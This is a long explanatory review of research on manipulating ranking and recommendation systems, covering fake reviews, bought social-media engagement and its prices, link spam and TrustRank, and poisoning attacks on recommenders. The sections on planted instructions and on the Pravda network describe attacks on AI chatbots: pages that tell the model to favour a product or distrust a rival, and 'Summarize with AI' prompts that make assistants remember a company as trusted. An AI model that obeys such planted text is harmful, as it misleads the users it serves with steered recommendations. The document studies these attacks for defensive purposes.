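For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio joined private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers, typically by offering to refund the price of a product in exchange for a five-star review. They recorded about 1,500 products whose sellers were asking for reviews, and then followed those products on Amazon. This meant they didn't have to guess from the text of a review whether somebody had paid for it. Reviewers recruited this way are real customers who bought the product, so a filter that looks for fake accounts would find nothing unusual.

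Ratings and review numbers rose while sellers were buying reviews, but the increase was short-lived. To find out whether the reviews also raised sales, the researchers used a brief period in which Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. Some sellers lost their bought reviews for reasons unrelated to demand for their products, so the researchers could isolate the reviews' effect on sales, which was large. After sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for newer products. This suggests that many customers found the products worse than they expected.

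This study is the strongest evidence so far that fake engagement changed what people did. It doesn't show what share of Amazon's products have fake reviews, because the sample includes only sellers who recruited reviewers in groups the researchers could find and join. Sellers who paid friends or used a more private broker are missing.

On GitHub, a website where programmers share software, users can star a project, and others often treat the number of stars as a sign of quality. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*, Hao He and colleagues (2025) searched the site's public records from 2019 to 2024 for accounts that gave a star and did almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that starred the same projects within a short time. They found about six million suspected fake stars in total, with a sharp rise in 2024.

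Most of the projects with suspected fake stars were short-lived and distributed malicious software. Some users may have installed malware because high star counts reassured them, although it isn't possible to tell from the stars alone how many did. Among the other projects, fake stars attracted real ones for less than two months and then became a liability.

By the time the researchers checked, GitHub had removed about 90% of the projects and 57% of the accounts they had flagged, far higher shares than among ordinary projects and accounts. This suggests that most of the flags were correct, at least for the projects. The removals are weaker evidence about individual stars, because GitHub may have removed a project for containing malware without deciding whether its stars were fake. They also give no information about fake stars that neither the researchers nor GitHub had noticed.

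### Buying engagement to see what survives

Researchers can be sure that engagement is fake if they buy it themselves. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, did this for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Latvia that has run such tests since 2019. Between September and November 2025 they set up 28 fake accounts on seven platforms, published 126 non-political posts and paid ten sellers to promote them. The posts received almost 100,000 likes, comments, shares and views from 30,011 accounts. The reported price was €252, but the study gives the same price for a separate test on advertisements, so one of the figures may be a mistake.

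After four weeks, 43% of the fake engagement remained on X, 56% on YouTube, 70% on the Russian network VKontakte, 79% on Facebook and 84% on Instagram. All of it remained on Bluesky, a smaller rival to X. The study gives two figures for TikTok, 68% in a table and 83% in the text. Either is an improvement on 2024, when almost all of it remained there. Every platform the researchers had also tested in 2024 removed more than it had then.

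Platforms have become better at removing fake accounts too. Five weeks after the purchases, they had removed an average of 50% of the accounts that supplied the engagement, compared with 13% in 2024. But removing an account doesn't necessarily remove its engagement. VKontakte deleted 96% of the fake accounts, but 70% of the engagement remained. Bluesky deleted 55% of the accounts and none of the engagement. An attacker who needs a post to look popular for a few weeks could therefore lose nearly every account and still keep most of the engagement they bought.

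The researchers also reported a sample of the fake accounts to each platform. No platform removed more than a quarter of them within five days, and X and VKontakte removed fewer than 3%. Reports by ordinary users therefore do little to remove fake accounts that the automatic systems have missed. TikTok removed the fake activity from a sample of posts that the researchers sent it directly, but left similar activity on posts they had not sent. It could evidently recognise the activity once told about it, so the weakness seems to be in its routine search.

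Results for comments on advertisements were less consistent. After three days, none of the comments the researchers had bought were visible on TikTok and fewer than 1% were visible on Facebook, while Instagram showed more than three times as many as they had paid for. A platform that resists one kind of fake engagement may still be vulnerable to another, even when both come from the same sellers.

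These tests measure whether fake engagement stays visible, not whether it affects ranking. A platform could leave a thousand fake likes on a post but ignore them when deciding whom to show it to. To measure the effect on ranking, researchers would have to publish many similar posts, buy likes for a random half and compare how many real people saw each half. The purchases also came from the cheapest and most openly advertised services. A state that builds its own network of accounts might evade removal more often.

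The accounts that delivered the engagement also promoted other content. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that most of what they promoted was commercial, including cryptocurrency scams, but some accounts followed Indian politicians, reposted criticism of the Biden administration or praised China's armed forces. This doesn't prove that any of those politicians or governments paid for support. Bots may follow well-known accounts to look like ordinary users, and anyone can buy fake followers for somebody else, including an opponent they want to embarrass.

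### What fake accounts cost

The NATO centre's study also recorded the average price of a fake account in three markets. In 2025 it ranged from 0.8 euro cents on Instagram to 71.5 cents on VKontakte. Prices are a rough measure of how well a platform resists fake accounts, because sellers charge more for accounts that are hard to create. However, prices also depend on demand and don't reflect later removals by the platform.

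The table below allows for removals. If a share *r* of accounts disappears within five weeks, an attacker who wants 1,000 to survive has to buy 1,000/(1 − *r*) accounts. On X, 82% disappeared, so the attacker would have to buy about 5,560.

| Platform | Price of 1,000 accounts | Removed within five weeks | Cost of 1,000 survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | €8 | 22% | €10 |
| X | €13 | 82% | €72 |
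| YouTube | €67 | 55% | €149 |
| TikTok | €72 | 4% | €75 |
| Facebook | €86 | 39% | €141 |
| Bluesky | €116 | 55% | €258 |
| VKontakte | €715 | 96% | €17,900 |

X accounts cost less than a fifth as much as TikTok accounts, but the two platforms are about equally expensive to attack once removals are factored in. The calculation assumes that accounts for sale disappear at the same rate as those that delivered the bought engagement, but accounts that stay inactive until needed might last longer.

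At these prices, the 25,000 TikTok accounts reported in the Romanian intelligence files would cost about €1,800. That is less than 1% of what promoters were paid, according to the same files. If both figures are right, paying real people was by far the more expensive part of the campaign.

Attackers who don't want to run accounts can buy engagement instead. In the NATO centre's test, €10 bought 156,000 views on X, so a million views for a clip like those before the US midterms would cost about €64. *Cost of fake engagement on social media isn't the issue* (Davison, 2026) reports much higher prices from the security company Surfshark. Its cheapest views, on TikTok, cost $1.40 per thousand, nearly twenty times the NATO centre's price on X. Surfshark sells online security products, so it has some interest in drawing attention to the threat. But a buyer who pays the first advertised price will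 also pay more than one who shops around, and a small business or a single angry person could afford either price.

Fake views are cheap partly because they are hard to remove. Surfshark's security chief, Tomas Stamulis, told Davison that when a platform removes a bot, its comments disappear but its views remain in the count. In Surfshark's data, the average price of 1,000 fake comments ranged from $93 on YouTube to $287 on Facebook. If cost were the only consideration, a system would therefore be safer counting comments than views, but honest users leave far fewer comments.

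Many platforms ask new users to confirm a phone number, and sellers rent out numbers to pass these checks. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which researchers at the University of Cambridge launched in 2025, tracks what they charge. Over the year to July 2025, passing one check cost an average of $0.26 with a US number, $0.10 with a British one and $4.93 with a Japanese one. Japan's strict identification rules for SIM cards probably explain part of its higher price. At those prices, passing 500 checks would have cost about $130 with US numbers and $2,465 with Japanese ones, and even the higher sum would not deter a political campaign or a large company.

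The index also provides rare evidence of demand. In the month before national elections, prices for local phone numbers rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. Both apps can show other users a number's country code, so someone posing as a local voter needs a local number. The rise suggests that some buyers were buying because of the elections, but it can't show who they were or whether their messages persuaded anyone.

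### The fakes that nobody finds

Except for the purchase tests, most of these measurements rely on somebody recognising manipulation, which careful attackers try to make difficult. Smith spread his streams over thousands of songs, and the people behind Twitter's fake trends deleted their posts. The company Cyabra, which analysed social media for the NATO centre's study, found that newer bots post less often and use AI to write comments that fit the conversation they join. Of 3,622 profiles that discussed Russia's drone incursion into Poland in September 2025, it classified 22% as fake. Cyabra's analysts checked the results, but nobody outside the company knows which profiles were fake, so the true share could be higher or lower.

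A detector can wrongly flag real users, which researchers can check by examining a sample of the accounts it flagged. It can also miss fake accounts, but measuring that requires a set of fakes found in some other way. If a detector flags 20% of accounts and is right about all of them, the true share of fakes could be anywhere from 20% to 100%.

One common method of estimating how many fake accounts go undetected compares two detectors. Suppose one finds 600 fake accounts, another finds 500, and 300 appear on both lists. The second detector found half of the accounts on the first list. If it also finds half of all fakes, there must be about 1,000 in total. But the method assumes that the detectors miss accounts independently of each other. If another 1,000 fakes are so convincing that neither detector can find them, the estimate is still 1,000 when the true total is 2,000. Most detectors look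 for similar things, such as accounts that act at the same moment, so they are likely to miss the same accounts.

Comparisons over time are also hard to interpret, because the amount of fake engagement detected depends on how well it is hidden. The rise in suspected fake stars on GitHub in 2024 could mean that people bought more of them, or it could partly reflect buyers becoming careless enough to detect. A fall could mean that a platform drove attackers out or that they learned to hide.

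Payment records offer a way to measure the market without examining accounts. Latvia's financial intelligence unit tried to trace the cryptocurrency payments that the NATO centre's researchers had made to their ten sellers, but could reliably follow only four of them. One address, which belonged to a seller apparently based in Russia, had received $265,261 in 681 payments since September 2023. Its monthly income fell sharply after the election year of 2024. The true total is probably higher, because a seller can create a new address in seconds and the investigators could count only the addresses they had linked to a seller.

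## Search engine manipulation, from link schemes to AI answers

Links between websites are another signal that anyone can create or buy. Search engines have counted them since the 1990s, and site owners have been inflating the count for almost as long. Many search engines and chatbots now also generate answers from the pages they find, so an attacker can try to influence the text an AI model uses as well as where a page ranks.

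### How PageRank turns links into scores

PageRank, Google's original method, gives every page the same small score to start with. Each page then passes on most of its score, split equally among the pages it links to. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, write the score *r* of a page *p* as:

r(p) = α × Σ r(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α)/N

The sum covers every page *q* that links to *p*. Here ω(q) is the number of links on page *q*, *N* is the number of pages on the web, and α is a constant, usually 0.85. Since the scores depend on one another, a computer starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the scores barely change.

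The table applies this formula to the same paper's example of a four-page web, and then to a version in which the owners of pages 1 and 4 agree to link only to each other.

| Page | Original links | Original score | Links after the deal | Score after the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | to 2 | 0.04 | to 4 | 0.39 |
| 2 | to 3 | 0.13 | to 3 | 0.08 |
| 3 | to 2 and 4 | 0.15 | to 2 and 4 | 0.11 |
| 4 | none | 0.10 | to 1 | 0.42 |

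Page 3 originally ranks first even though it has only one incoming link, because that link comes from page 2, which links to nothing else. After the deal, page 4's score roughly quadruples and page 1's rises tenfold, although the owners of pages 2 and 3 have not changed any links. Pages 1 and 4 now pass the same score back and forth, losing only 15% of it each time.

An attacker on the real web can create as many pages as they like. Let *b* be the score of a page that nobody links to. If *k* new pages all link to one target, and the target links back to each of them, the target's score is *b*(1 + α*k*)/(1 − α²). With α = 0.85, the score is about 310*b* for 100 supporting pages and about 3,070*b* for 1,000. Each extra page adds the same amount, however many the attacker has already created.

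But on a web of billions of pages, *b* is tiny. A single link from an established site can count for more than thousands of links from new ones, which is why people pay established sites for links.

### The J.C. Penney links

The best-known case of bought links involved J.C. Penney, a US department store chain. In February 2011 The New York Times reported that Penney had spent months at or near the top of Google's results for everyday searches such as "dresses" and "bedding". The newspaper found thousands of links to Penney's site on hundreds of other sites, many of them unrelated to clothes or furniture. Penney said it had not authorised the links.

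Google then lowered Penney's rankings by hand. According to The Drum's *New York Times exposes JC Penney’s Google search secrets* (2011), Penney was the top result for "living room furniture" at 7pm on a Wednesday and number 68 by 9pm. Penney fired its search consultants. Such a scheme had a large potential reward, because an advertising network had found that the top result received 34% of the traffic from Google, about twice as much as the second.

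The links were real and Google treated them as a violation, but the sudden fall in rankings reflects the size of the penalty rather than how much the links had helped. A large retailer would have ranked well for many of these searches anyway. The case also shows a weakness in Google's detection at the time, since the scheme ran for months and Google acted only after a newspaper asked about it.

### What Google allows and forbids

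Most search engine optimisation (SEO), the work of making a site appear higher in search results, breaks no rules. It includes writing clear titles and making sure search engines can read the page. *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024) cites a study that classed 58% of more than 250,000 search results as certainly optimised.

Google's spam policies prohibit techniques that deceive users or manipulate its systems. They forbid buying links to improve a ranking, but allow paid links for advertising if the site labels them as links Google should not count. They also forbid "excessive" link exchanges, so a deal like the one between pages 1 and 4 could be harmless between two sites but spam among two hundred. Whether a link counts as spam depends largely on why somebody created it, which software cannot observe. Gyöngyi and colleagues made the same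 point about sites that repeatedly link to each other, which may be partners or cheating.

Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced two rules against ways of gaining rank without buying links, and a third against buying expired web addresses to exploit their old reputation. One of the first two bans "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, with little value for users, whether a person or an AI model wrote them.

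The other rule covers paying a trusted site to host a page so that the page benefits from the site's reputation. Google generally presumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its site, so a casino company can gain by paying a medical site to host its page about the "best casinos". Outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, Google's staff can penalise such a page. Inside the EEA, Google may instead treat that part of the site as separate and rank it on its own merits. In principle, removing the borrowed reputation is enough to make the arrangement pointless, even without a penalty. The European approach is slower, though, because the page does not lose the main site's ranking signals immediately.

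Google's definition of spam now also covers attempts to manipulate the AI-written answers in its search results.

### Measuring the quality of search results

In *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues tried to measure how much spam gets past search engines' rules by following the results of Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year on 7,392 product-review queries. Only a small share of the web's product reviews used affiliate links, which pay the site when a reader buys something, but most of the reviews in the search results did. Higher-ranked pages tended to be more heavily optimised and to have simpler, more repetitive text. Search engine updates noticeably reduced spam, but usually not for long.

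The answer to the title's question was mixed, since Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the beginning. The study also covered searches such as "best headphones", where spam is most profitable because the searcher is about to spend money. The results therefore provide little evidence about searches for a historical date or a bus timetable.

*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) examines searches for which Google warned that the results might be poor. It reports that only 35.7% of the web addresses that Google returned for a given query in October 2023 still appeared in March 2024. Google made three general updates and two spam updates during the study, but they had no large effect on the average quality of the sites. The researchers caution that an average can hide changes for particular kinds of query.

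Attackers can take over all the top results for a search query. *Reflected Search Poisoning for Illicit Promotion* (2024) reports that on 26 September 2023, the top 20 Google results for the Chinese phrase for "USA diploma" were all advertisements for fake certificates. The advertisers exploited pages that display whatever text a link contains, which made their advertisements appear under the addresses of popular sites without their having to break into those sites. This was one query on one day, so it doesn't show how common the problem was.

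Outsiders may find such measurements harder in future. Most of these studies collect data through automated searches, which Google's spam policies forbid without permission. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade press reports that, since September 2026, Google has shown altered results to software it suspects of tracking rankings. Tracking companies' estimates of the share of pages affected range from 5% to 20%. If the reports are right, a researcher could mistake the altered results for a change in what ordinary users see.

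### When a model writes the answer

A chatbot that searches the web turns the user's question into one or more queries, retrieves some pages and copies parts of them into a language model's input. The model then writes an answer, often with links to its sources. False text can affect the answer if it is in the retrieved pages or in the data a developer used to train the model months earlier.

*GEOHunter* (2026) maps a real network that places content for AI systems to find. The paper explains that older search spam could raise a page's rank but still needed somebody to click on it, while text that a chatbot uses can reach people who never see the page.

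In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023) named the legitimate version of this work generative engine optimisation. They rewrote web pages in several ways, gave them to a model alongside competing pages, and measured how prominently each page appeared in the answer. Adding quotations, statistics and citations worked well, and the best methods raised a page's visibility by up to 40%.

This 40% is a relative increase, so a page that had supplied 20% of an answer would now supply 28%. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey of the research since then, rejects the figure as a general claim because it is the highest result on one measure in one set-up. Later studies found that general writing tips transfer poorly between systems. The relevance of the pages and the order in which the model receives them often matter more than the rewriting. Gains can shrink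 when competitors also optimise, and rewriting a page can make it harder for the search engine to find.

That last problem does not show up in most experiments because, as *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) notes, they keep the set of retrieved pages fixed. They therefore skip the attacker's hardest step, which is getting the page retrieved. For this reason, the survey expresses low confidence that legitimate optimisation has a lasting effect on how easily a page is found across several AI systems.

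A more realistic test has to put pages online and wait for search systems to discover them. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that does this with 80 fictional brands. Because nobody else has written about these brands, a chatbot that recommends one must have got the name from the planted pages. But the lack of other coverage makes the test unlike a real market, where an established brand has thousands of independent pages about it.

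### Planted instructions

Some attackers put instructions to the model in their web pages, rather than only making the pages more persuasive. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, tested this on live services, including the search engines Bing and Perplexity. When they asked Bing to recommend a camera, the attack made the chosen camera 2.5 times as likely to be recommended. A website could also hurt a rival by claiming that it was unsafe, which might lead the model to ignore the rival's page.

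The researchers found that attackers faced a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant recommends each of two cameras 40% of the time. If one manufacturer attacks, its camera rises to 70% and the other falls to 10%. If both attack, the assistant gives muddled answers or treats the cameras as suspect, and recommends each only 20% of the time. Whatever the other does, each company does better by attacking, although both would prefer that neither did. Developers have changed these services since 2024, so the 2.5 figure may no longer hold, but companies still have the same incentive to attack.

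Companies are already trying to influence AI assistants through their memory, which lets many of them carry facts about a user from one conversation to the next. Microsoft (2026) found websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons that open the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt includes a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant obeys, one click could affect its recommendations weeks later. In links from 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft's researchers identified 50 such prompts from 31 companies, in fields including health and finance. All were real businesses, and one sold security products.

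This is good evidence of intent, since a request to remember a company as a trusted source has no other obvious purpose. However, it does not show how many attempts succeeded. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported earlier. The total also leaves out buttons whose links never appeared in the emails Microsoft examined. Users can check for this attack because most assistants let them view and delete stored memories.

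### A hot dog champion

Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, showed that an attacker may not need hidden instructions. He published an article on his little-visited personal website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, citing a recent contest in South Dakota, as he told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He reported in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that he soon appeared as the champion in answers from ChatGPT and Google.

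The test shows that a single page can determine a chatbot's answer when no other page contradicts it, but not that a single page could change what a chatbot says about a well-covered subject. Researchers call a subject with little reliable coverage a data void. An attacker can look for an existing void or, like Germain, invent a subject that nobody else has written about.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

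The best-studied attempt to influence chatbots is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* counts 150 domains, though other counts are higher. In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to reach AI models instead of human readers. Sadeghi and Blachez, who work for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten chatbots about false stories the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories 33% of the time. According to The Decoder, they debunked them in 48% of answers and gave no clear verdict in 18%.

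Six weeks later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported a much lower figure. Working from Britain and Switzerland, the researchers put 13 questions about Kremlin claims to four chatbots, repeating each to allow for random variation. Of 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) referred to a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda site to support a claim. The researchers criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for choosing obscure ones designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards.

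Alyukov and colleagues concluded that data voids explain the results better than "grooming", their term for deliberate manipulation of the models. The references to Pravda sites came almost entirely from narrow questions about details that mainstream media had not covered. But grooming could produce the same pattern, because a network that publishes millions of articles would also succeed first where it had the least competition, and it may have published the obscure stories to fill those gaps. The sample was also small, because the 416 answers came from only 13 questions.

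In the largest audit, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, December 2026), software wrote 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news reports about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. Fewer than 10% of the answers to questions about the propaganda agreed with it, and the rate was even lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. No model was best on every measure. Google's Gemini never cited Kremlin sites, Anthropic's Claude almost always corrected Kremlin views, and OpenAI's ChatGPT rarely agreed with them.

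Two other studies from 2026 found higher rates. The British think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers about claims by a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one in six answers supported or strengthened the claims, another 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them.

The other study, *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) by GDI, which studies disinformation, was deliberately difficult. It tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted but mainstream media barely covered. Both models repeated the claim in about 70% of answers, but did not always present it as true. Claude did so in 28% of those cases and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers on contested claims. When GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had captured a particular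 Ukrainian village, the replies ranged from a flat yes to saying there was no evidence.

The choice of questions explains most of the disagreement between audits. Suppose a chatbot endorses a false claim in 40% of answers about data voids and 2% of other answers. An audit with three quarters of its questions about data voids would report a rate of about 31%, while one with 5% would report about 4%, and both would be correct. To find out how often users receive propaganda, researchers would need to know what users ask, and the companies don't share those records.

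Better models may also explain part of the difference. In August 2026, the US broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard on a new test of 30 questions based on foreign propaganda. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that six chatbots handled the questions better than four search engines did. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) adds that the AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. The questions differed from those used in 2025, so the two NewsGuard tests do not measure a trend.

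Removing known propaganda sites may not be enough to keep their claims out of AI answers. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, reports filtering the Pravda network out of the training data, but this does not protect a chatbot that later finds the same sites through a search. GDI blocked 191 sites from Claude's search results. In 34 matched answers, the number with a blocked site among the results fell from 30 to one, but the number that agreed with the claim hardly differed (10 and 13). That sample is too small to rule out a benefit. Still, blocking a site does not create a reliable page to replace it, and the same claim may appear on unlisted sites.

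### Why averaging fails when there are few pages

Even the best-known robust estimators fail once half the data are false, and a chatbot's answer may rest on only one or two pages. Suppose an assistant answers a question separately from each page it retrieves and then chooses the most common answer. If it retrieves nine independent pages, the correct answer can still win when four of them are planted. If it retrieves two, one planted page is enough to produce a tie. If the only page it retrieves is a planted one, such as Germain's, the assistant gives the planted answer.

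Retrieving more pages helps only if honest pages on the subject exist. The attacker can choose the subject, and will prefer one with few honest pages. A large number of websites may also not be independent. If 150 sites under common control publish the same story, counting each site as a vote is the same mistake as counting 150 fake accounts as 150 people.

A false star rating is only one number in an average, whereas a planted page can contain instructions for the model to ignore the other pages, as in Nestaas and colleagues' experiment. Having the model answer from each page separately and taking a majority vote would prevent this. But many questions need facts from several pages, and the vote would then discard information that only one honest page contains.

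### Spreading trust from vetted sites

Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed TrustRank in 2004. It uses the PageRank formula but divides the starting score among a small set of pages that a person has checked, instead of equally among all pages. Trust then flows along links from those pages to the rest of the web.

A new page therefore starts with no trust, and an attacker gains nothing by creating a thousand of them. If a group of pages links only to one target and the target links back, the target's score is the trust that arrives from outside the group multiplied by 1/(1 − α²), or about 3.6, regardless of how many pages the group contains. Under PageRank, each extra page raised the score.

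Trust can still leak to colluding pages through a link from a vetted page. In the four-page web, suppose page 3 is the only vetted page and pages 1 and 4 are colluding. Page 4 scores 0.36 and page 1 scores 0.31, while page 3 itself scores 0.23, because page 3 links to page 4 and the trust then circulates between the colluding pages. If page 3's owner deletes that link, both colluding pages' scores fall to zero. Gyöngyi and colleagues knew that good sites sometimes link to bad ones. Spammers post links on unmoderated message boards, or publish something useful, such as copies of software manuals, to attract honest links.

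"Combating Web Spam with TrustRank" tested TrustRank on 31 million sites from the index of AltaVista, an early search engine. The researchers looked for sites from which links led to much of the web, checked 1,250 by hand and accepted only 178 as trusted starting points. They then divided all the sites into 20 groups, from the highest scores to the lowest, and examined a sample from each. Under PageRank, almost 20% of the usable sample in the second-highest group was spam. Under TrustRank, the top five groups contained virtually none.

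The checking took weeks, and the judge was one of the researchers, who had learned by watching search companies' experts. A search engine that kept only the top ten TrustRank groups would have lost 45% of the good sites in the sample, and 14% of the sites it kept would still have been spam. More than 13 million sites had no incoming links, so TrustRank gave them a score of zero, whether they were good or bad.

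*Topical TrustRank*, by Wu, Goel and Davison, points out that TrustRank's starting set of trusted sites may not cover every topic, and that the method favours large communities, whose members have more links. The paper proposes calculating trust separately for each topic, which reduces the problem but requires suitable starting sites in every topic. Systems can also spread trust between people, as the video recommender Tournesol does.

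Starting from vetted sites would have stopped Germain's article from influencing AI answers, since a little-visited personal site would have had almost no trust. It would be less effective against somebody who rents space on a trusted site, and Demos warns that propagandists already place false material on sites that look reliable. It would also make data voids harder to fill with accurate information, because the first accurate report from a small Ukrainian town may come from a local website that no trusted site has linked to yet.

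## Controlled experiments with fake profiles in recommender systems

Researchers can measure the effect of fake ratings by adding them to a laboratory copy of a recommender and comparing the results with and without them.

Most of these experiments follow the same steps. Researchers take a public dataset of ratings, for example from Amazon or MovieLens, and train a recommender on it. They choose a target item, add fake profiles equal in number to a few per cent of the real users, and retrain the recommender. (A profile is the full set of ratings from one account.) Then they measure the hit rate, which is the share of genuine users who have the target among their top ten recommendations.

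### Three simple attacks

In a push attack, every fake profile gives the target the highest rating. Each profile also rates other items, called fillers, because a profile that rated only the target would be easy to spot and would not resemble any real user. The table shows three common ways to add fillers on an invented film site.

| | Hit film | Comedy | Horror film | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
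| Number of honest ratings | 200 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Average honest rating | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Random attack | – | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Average attack | – | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Bandwagon attack | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

The random attack draws its filler ratings from around the average of all ratings on the site, here about 3.5. This can produce odd ratings, such as the 4 for a horror film that most people disliked. The average attack draws each filler rating from around that film's own average, which looks more normal but requires the attacker to know those averages. The bandwagon attack gives top marks to popular films and rates the other fillers at random. It requires very little knowledge, and the fake profile resembles many real ones because many users love the same popular films.

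Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, compared random, bandwagon and average attacks on a recommender based on matrix factorisation. They used Amazon book ratings and added fake profiles equal to 5% of the number of real users. The hit rate was 10.0% for the random attack, 7.3% for the bandwagon attack and 6.9% for the average attack. More realistic filler ratings did not make the attack stronger here, although they can make it harder to detect.

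### Optimised attacks

A more capable attacker can calculate which filler items would help the target most. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and Liu, 2020) does this with the influence function, a tool from robust statistics that estimates how much a result would change without a given piece of data. They used it to find the 400 real users whose ratings mattered most to the predictions for the target, then chose fillers that would move the target up those users' recommendation lists. Each fake profile rated the target and at most 20 fillers.

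The table gives their results on a dataset of 11,534 users and 25,229 items from Yelp, a review site. The last column shows the hit rate after a detector removed the accounts it classified as fake.

| Fake profiles | Share of real users | Hit rate | Hit rate with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.15% | 0.10% |
| 35 | 0.3% | 6.4% | 2.4% |
| 58 | 0.5% | 22.6% | 4.7% |
| 115 | 1% | 44.2% | 18.3% |
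| 346 | 3% | 54.3% | 39.7% |
| 577 | 5% | 68.1% | 45.0% |

Adding 58 fake profiles raised the number of real users with the target in their top ten from about 17 to about 2,600. On a smaller set of Amazon music ratings, the same share of fake profiles raised the hit rate from 0.17% to 15.2%.

Optimisation helped most when the attacker had few fake accounts. With 35 fake accounts on Yelp, an older attack that chose its filler items at random had a hit rate of only 2.2%, about a third of the optimised attack's. With 577 fake accounts, the older attack's hit rate was 64.4%, so the number of accounts mattered far more at that scale than how well the attacker used them.

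The percentages make these attacks look smaller than they are. The average item in the Yelp data had only 20 ratings, so 58 fake profiles would outnumber its honest raters by almost three to one. In the music data, the average item had about six ratings, and 0.5% of users amounted to 44 accounts. A robust estimator can't protect an item whose ratings are mostly false, even if nearly all the accounts on the platform are genuine.

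Fang and colleagues gave the attacker every rating in the dataset and full details of the recommender, which no outsider would have. They also tested an attacker who saw only some of the ratings and did not know how many numbers the recommender learned for each user. That attack was weaker, but it still beat the better of the two older attacks under the same conditions.

### Profiles written by language models

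Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker with no access to the platform's data. They had the language model GPT-4o-mini invent customers who might want the target product, then choose, rate and review other products as those customers would. The test covered books, car products and pet supplies on Amazon, again with 5% fake profiles.

On recommenders that used only ratings, hit rates ranged from 2% to 19%. The language model was usually stronger than the simple attacks, but the margin varied. For books, under matrix factorisation, it reached 18.9%, the same as a simple attack that gives popular items the highest rating and all other fillers the lowest. For pet supplies, it reached 9.3%, compared with 11.6% for that simple attack.

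Recommenders that also used the text of reviews were much harder to manipulate. The language model had the highest hit rate in five of the six tests, but its hit rate never exceeded 2.7%. The text may have made a few false ratings matter less by giving these systems a second source of information about each product. The attack worked best on users who had rated few products and on unpopular products. The result for unpopular products agrees with Lam and Riedl's finding that obscure films gained most from false praise.

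### Attacks that need no fake ratings

In the simulation by De Toni and colleagues, false "Not Interested" clicks made a safety filter stricter for everyone, because the filter has to keep the average share of unwanted videos below a limit and the false clicks count towards that limit. If the limit is 5% and 1% of users mark everything they see as unwanted, the system has to keep the share for everyone else to about 4%. The effect grows in proportion to the number of attackers.

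Recommendations got worse because the system replaced the videos it filtered out with ones the viewer had already watched. In the worst case, 80% of recommendations were repeats. The other users saw less unwanted content than the limit allowed, so the filter would have appeared to work well to a platform that monitored only that figure.

The worst case assumed that the attackers could see the platform's private estimate of how risky each video was. In one comparison, 0.2% of users pressed the button on a tenth of the videos they saw. Ranking quality fell by about 10% when they chose videos using the private estimates, but by 2% when they used the number of likes, which anyone can see.

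As a remedy, the researchers calculated a separate threshold for each user, so that false clicks affect only the feed of the person who makes them. In the simulation, this cut the number of repeated videos by about 99%. But each threshold then depends on one person's data. Under the method's formula, enforcing a 1% limit takes at least 99 observations of a user, even one who never presses the button, so new users would need a default setting.

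In *Recommender Systems for Democracy*, Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues (2025) studied Smartvote, a Swiss website that recommends election candidates to voters. It compares a voter's answers to 75 questions with those of the candidates and ranks the candidates by how well they match. Up to 20% of eligible voters used it in 2023. The researchers found 11 ways to bias its recommendations and tested them on data from two national elections.

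Seven of the 11 attacks require control of the application or its questions. The operator could change the matching formula, the weights, the order of the questions, the way the site displays scores or the rule for breaking ties, which Smartvote broke by surname. Whoever writes the questions could choose ones that suit a party, which raised one party's visibility by 261%, or ask nearly the same question twice so that it counts double. The non-profit organisation Politools both runs Smartvote and writes its questions, so voters have to trust it not to use any of these seven attacks.

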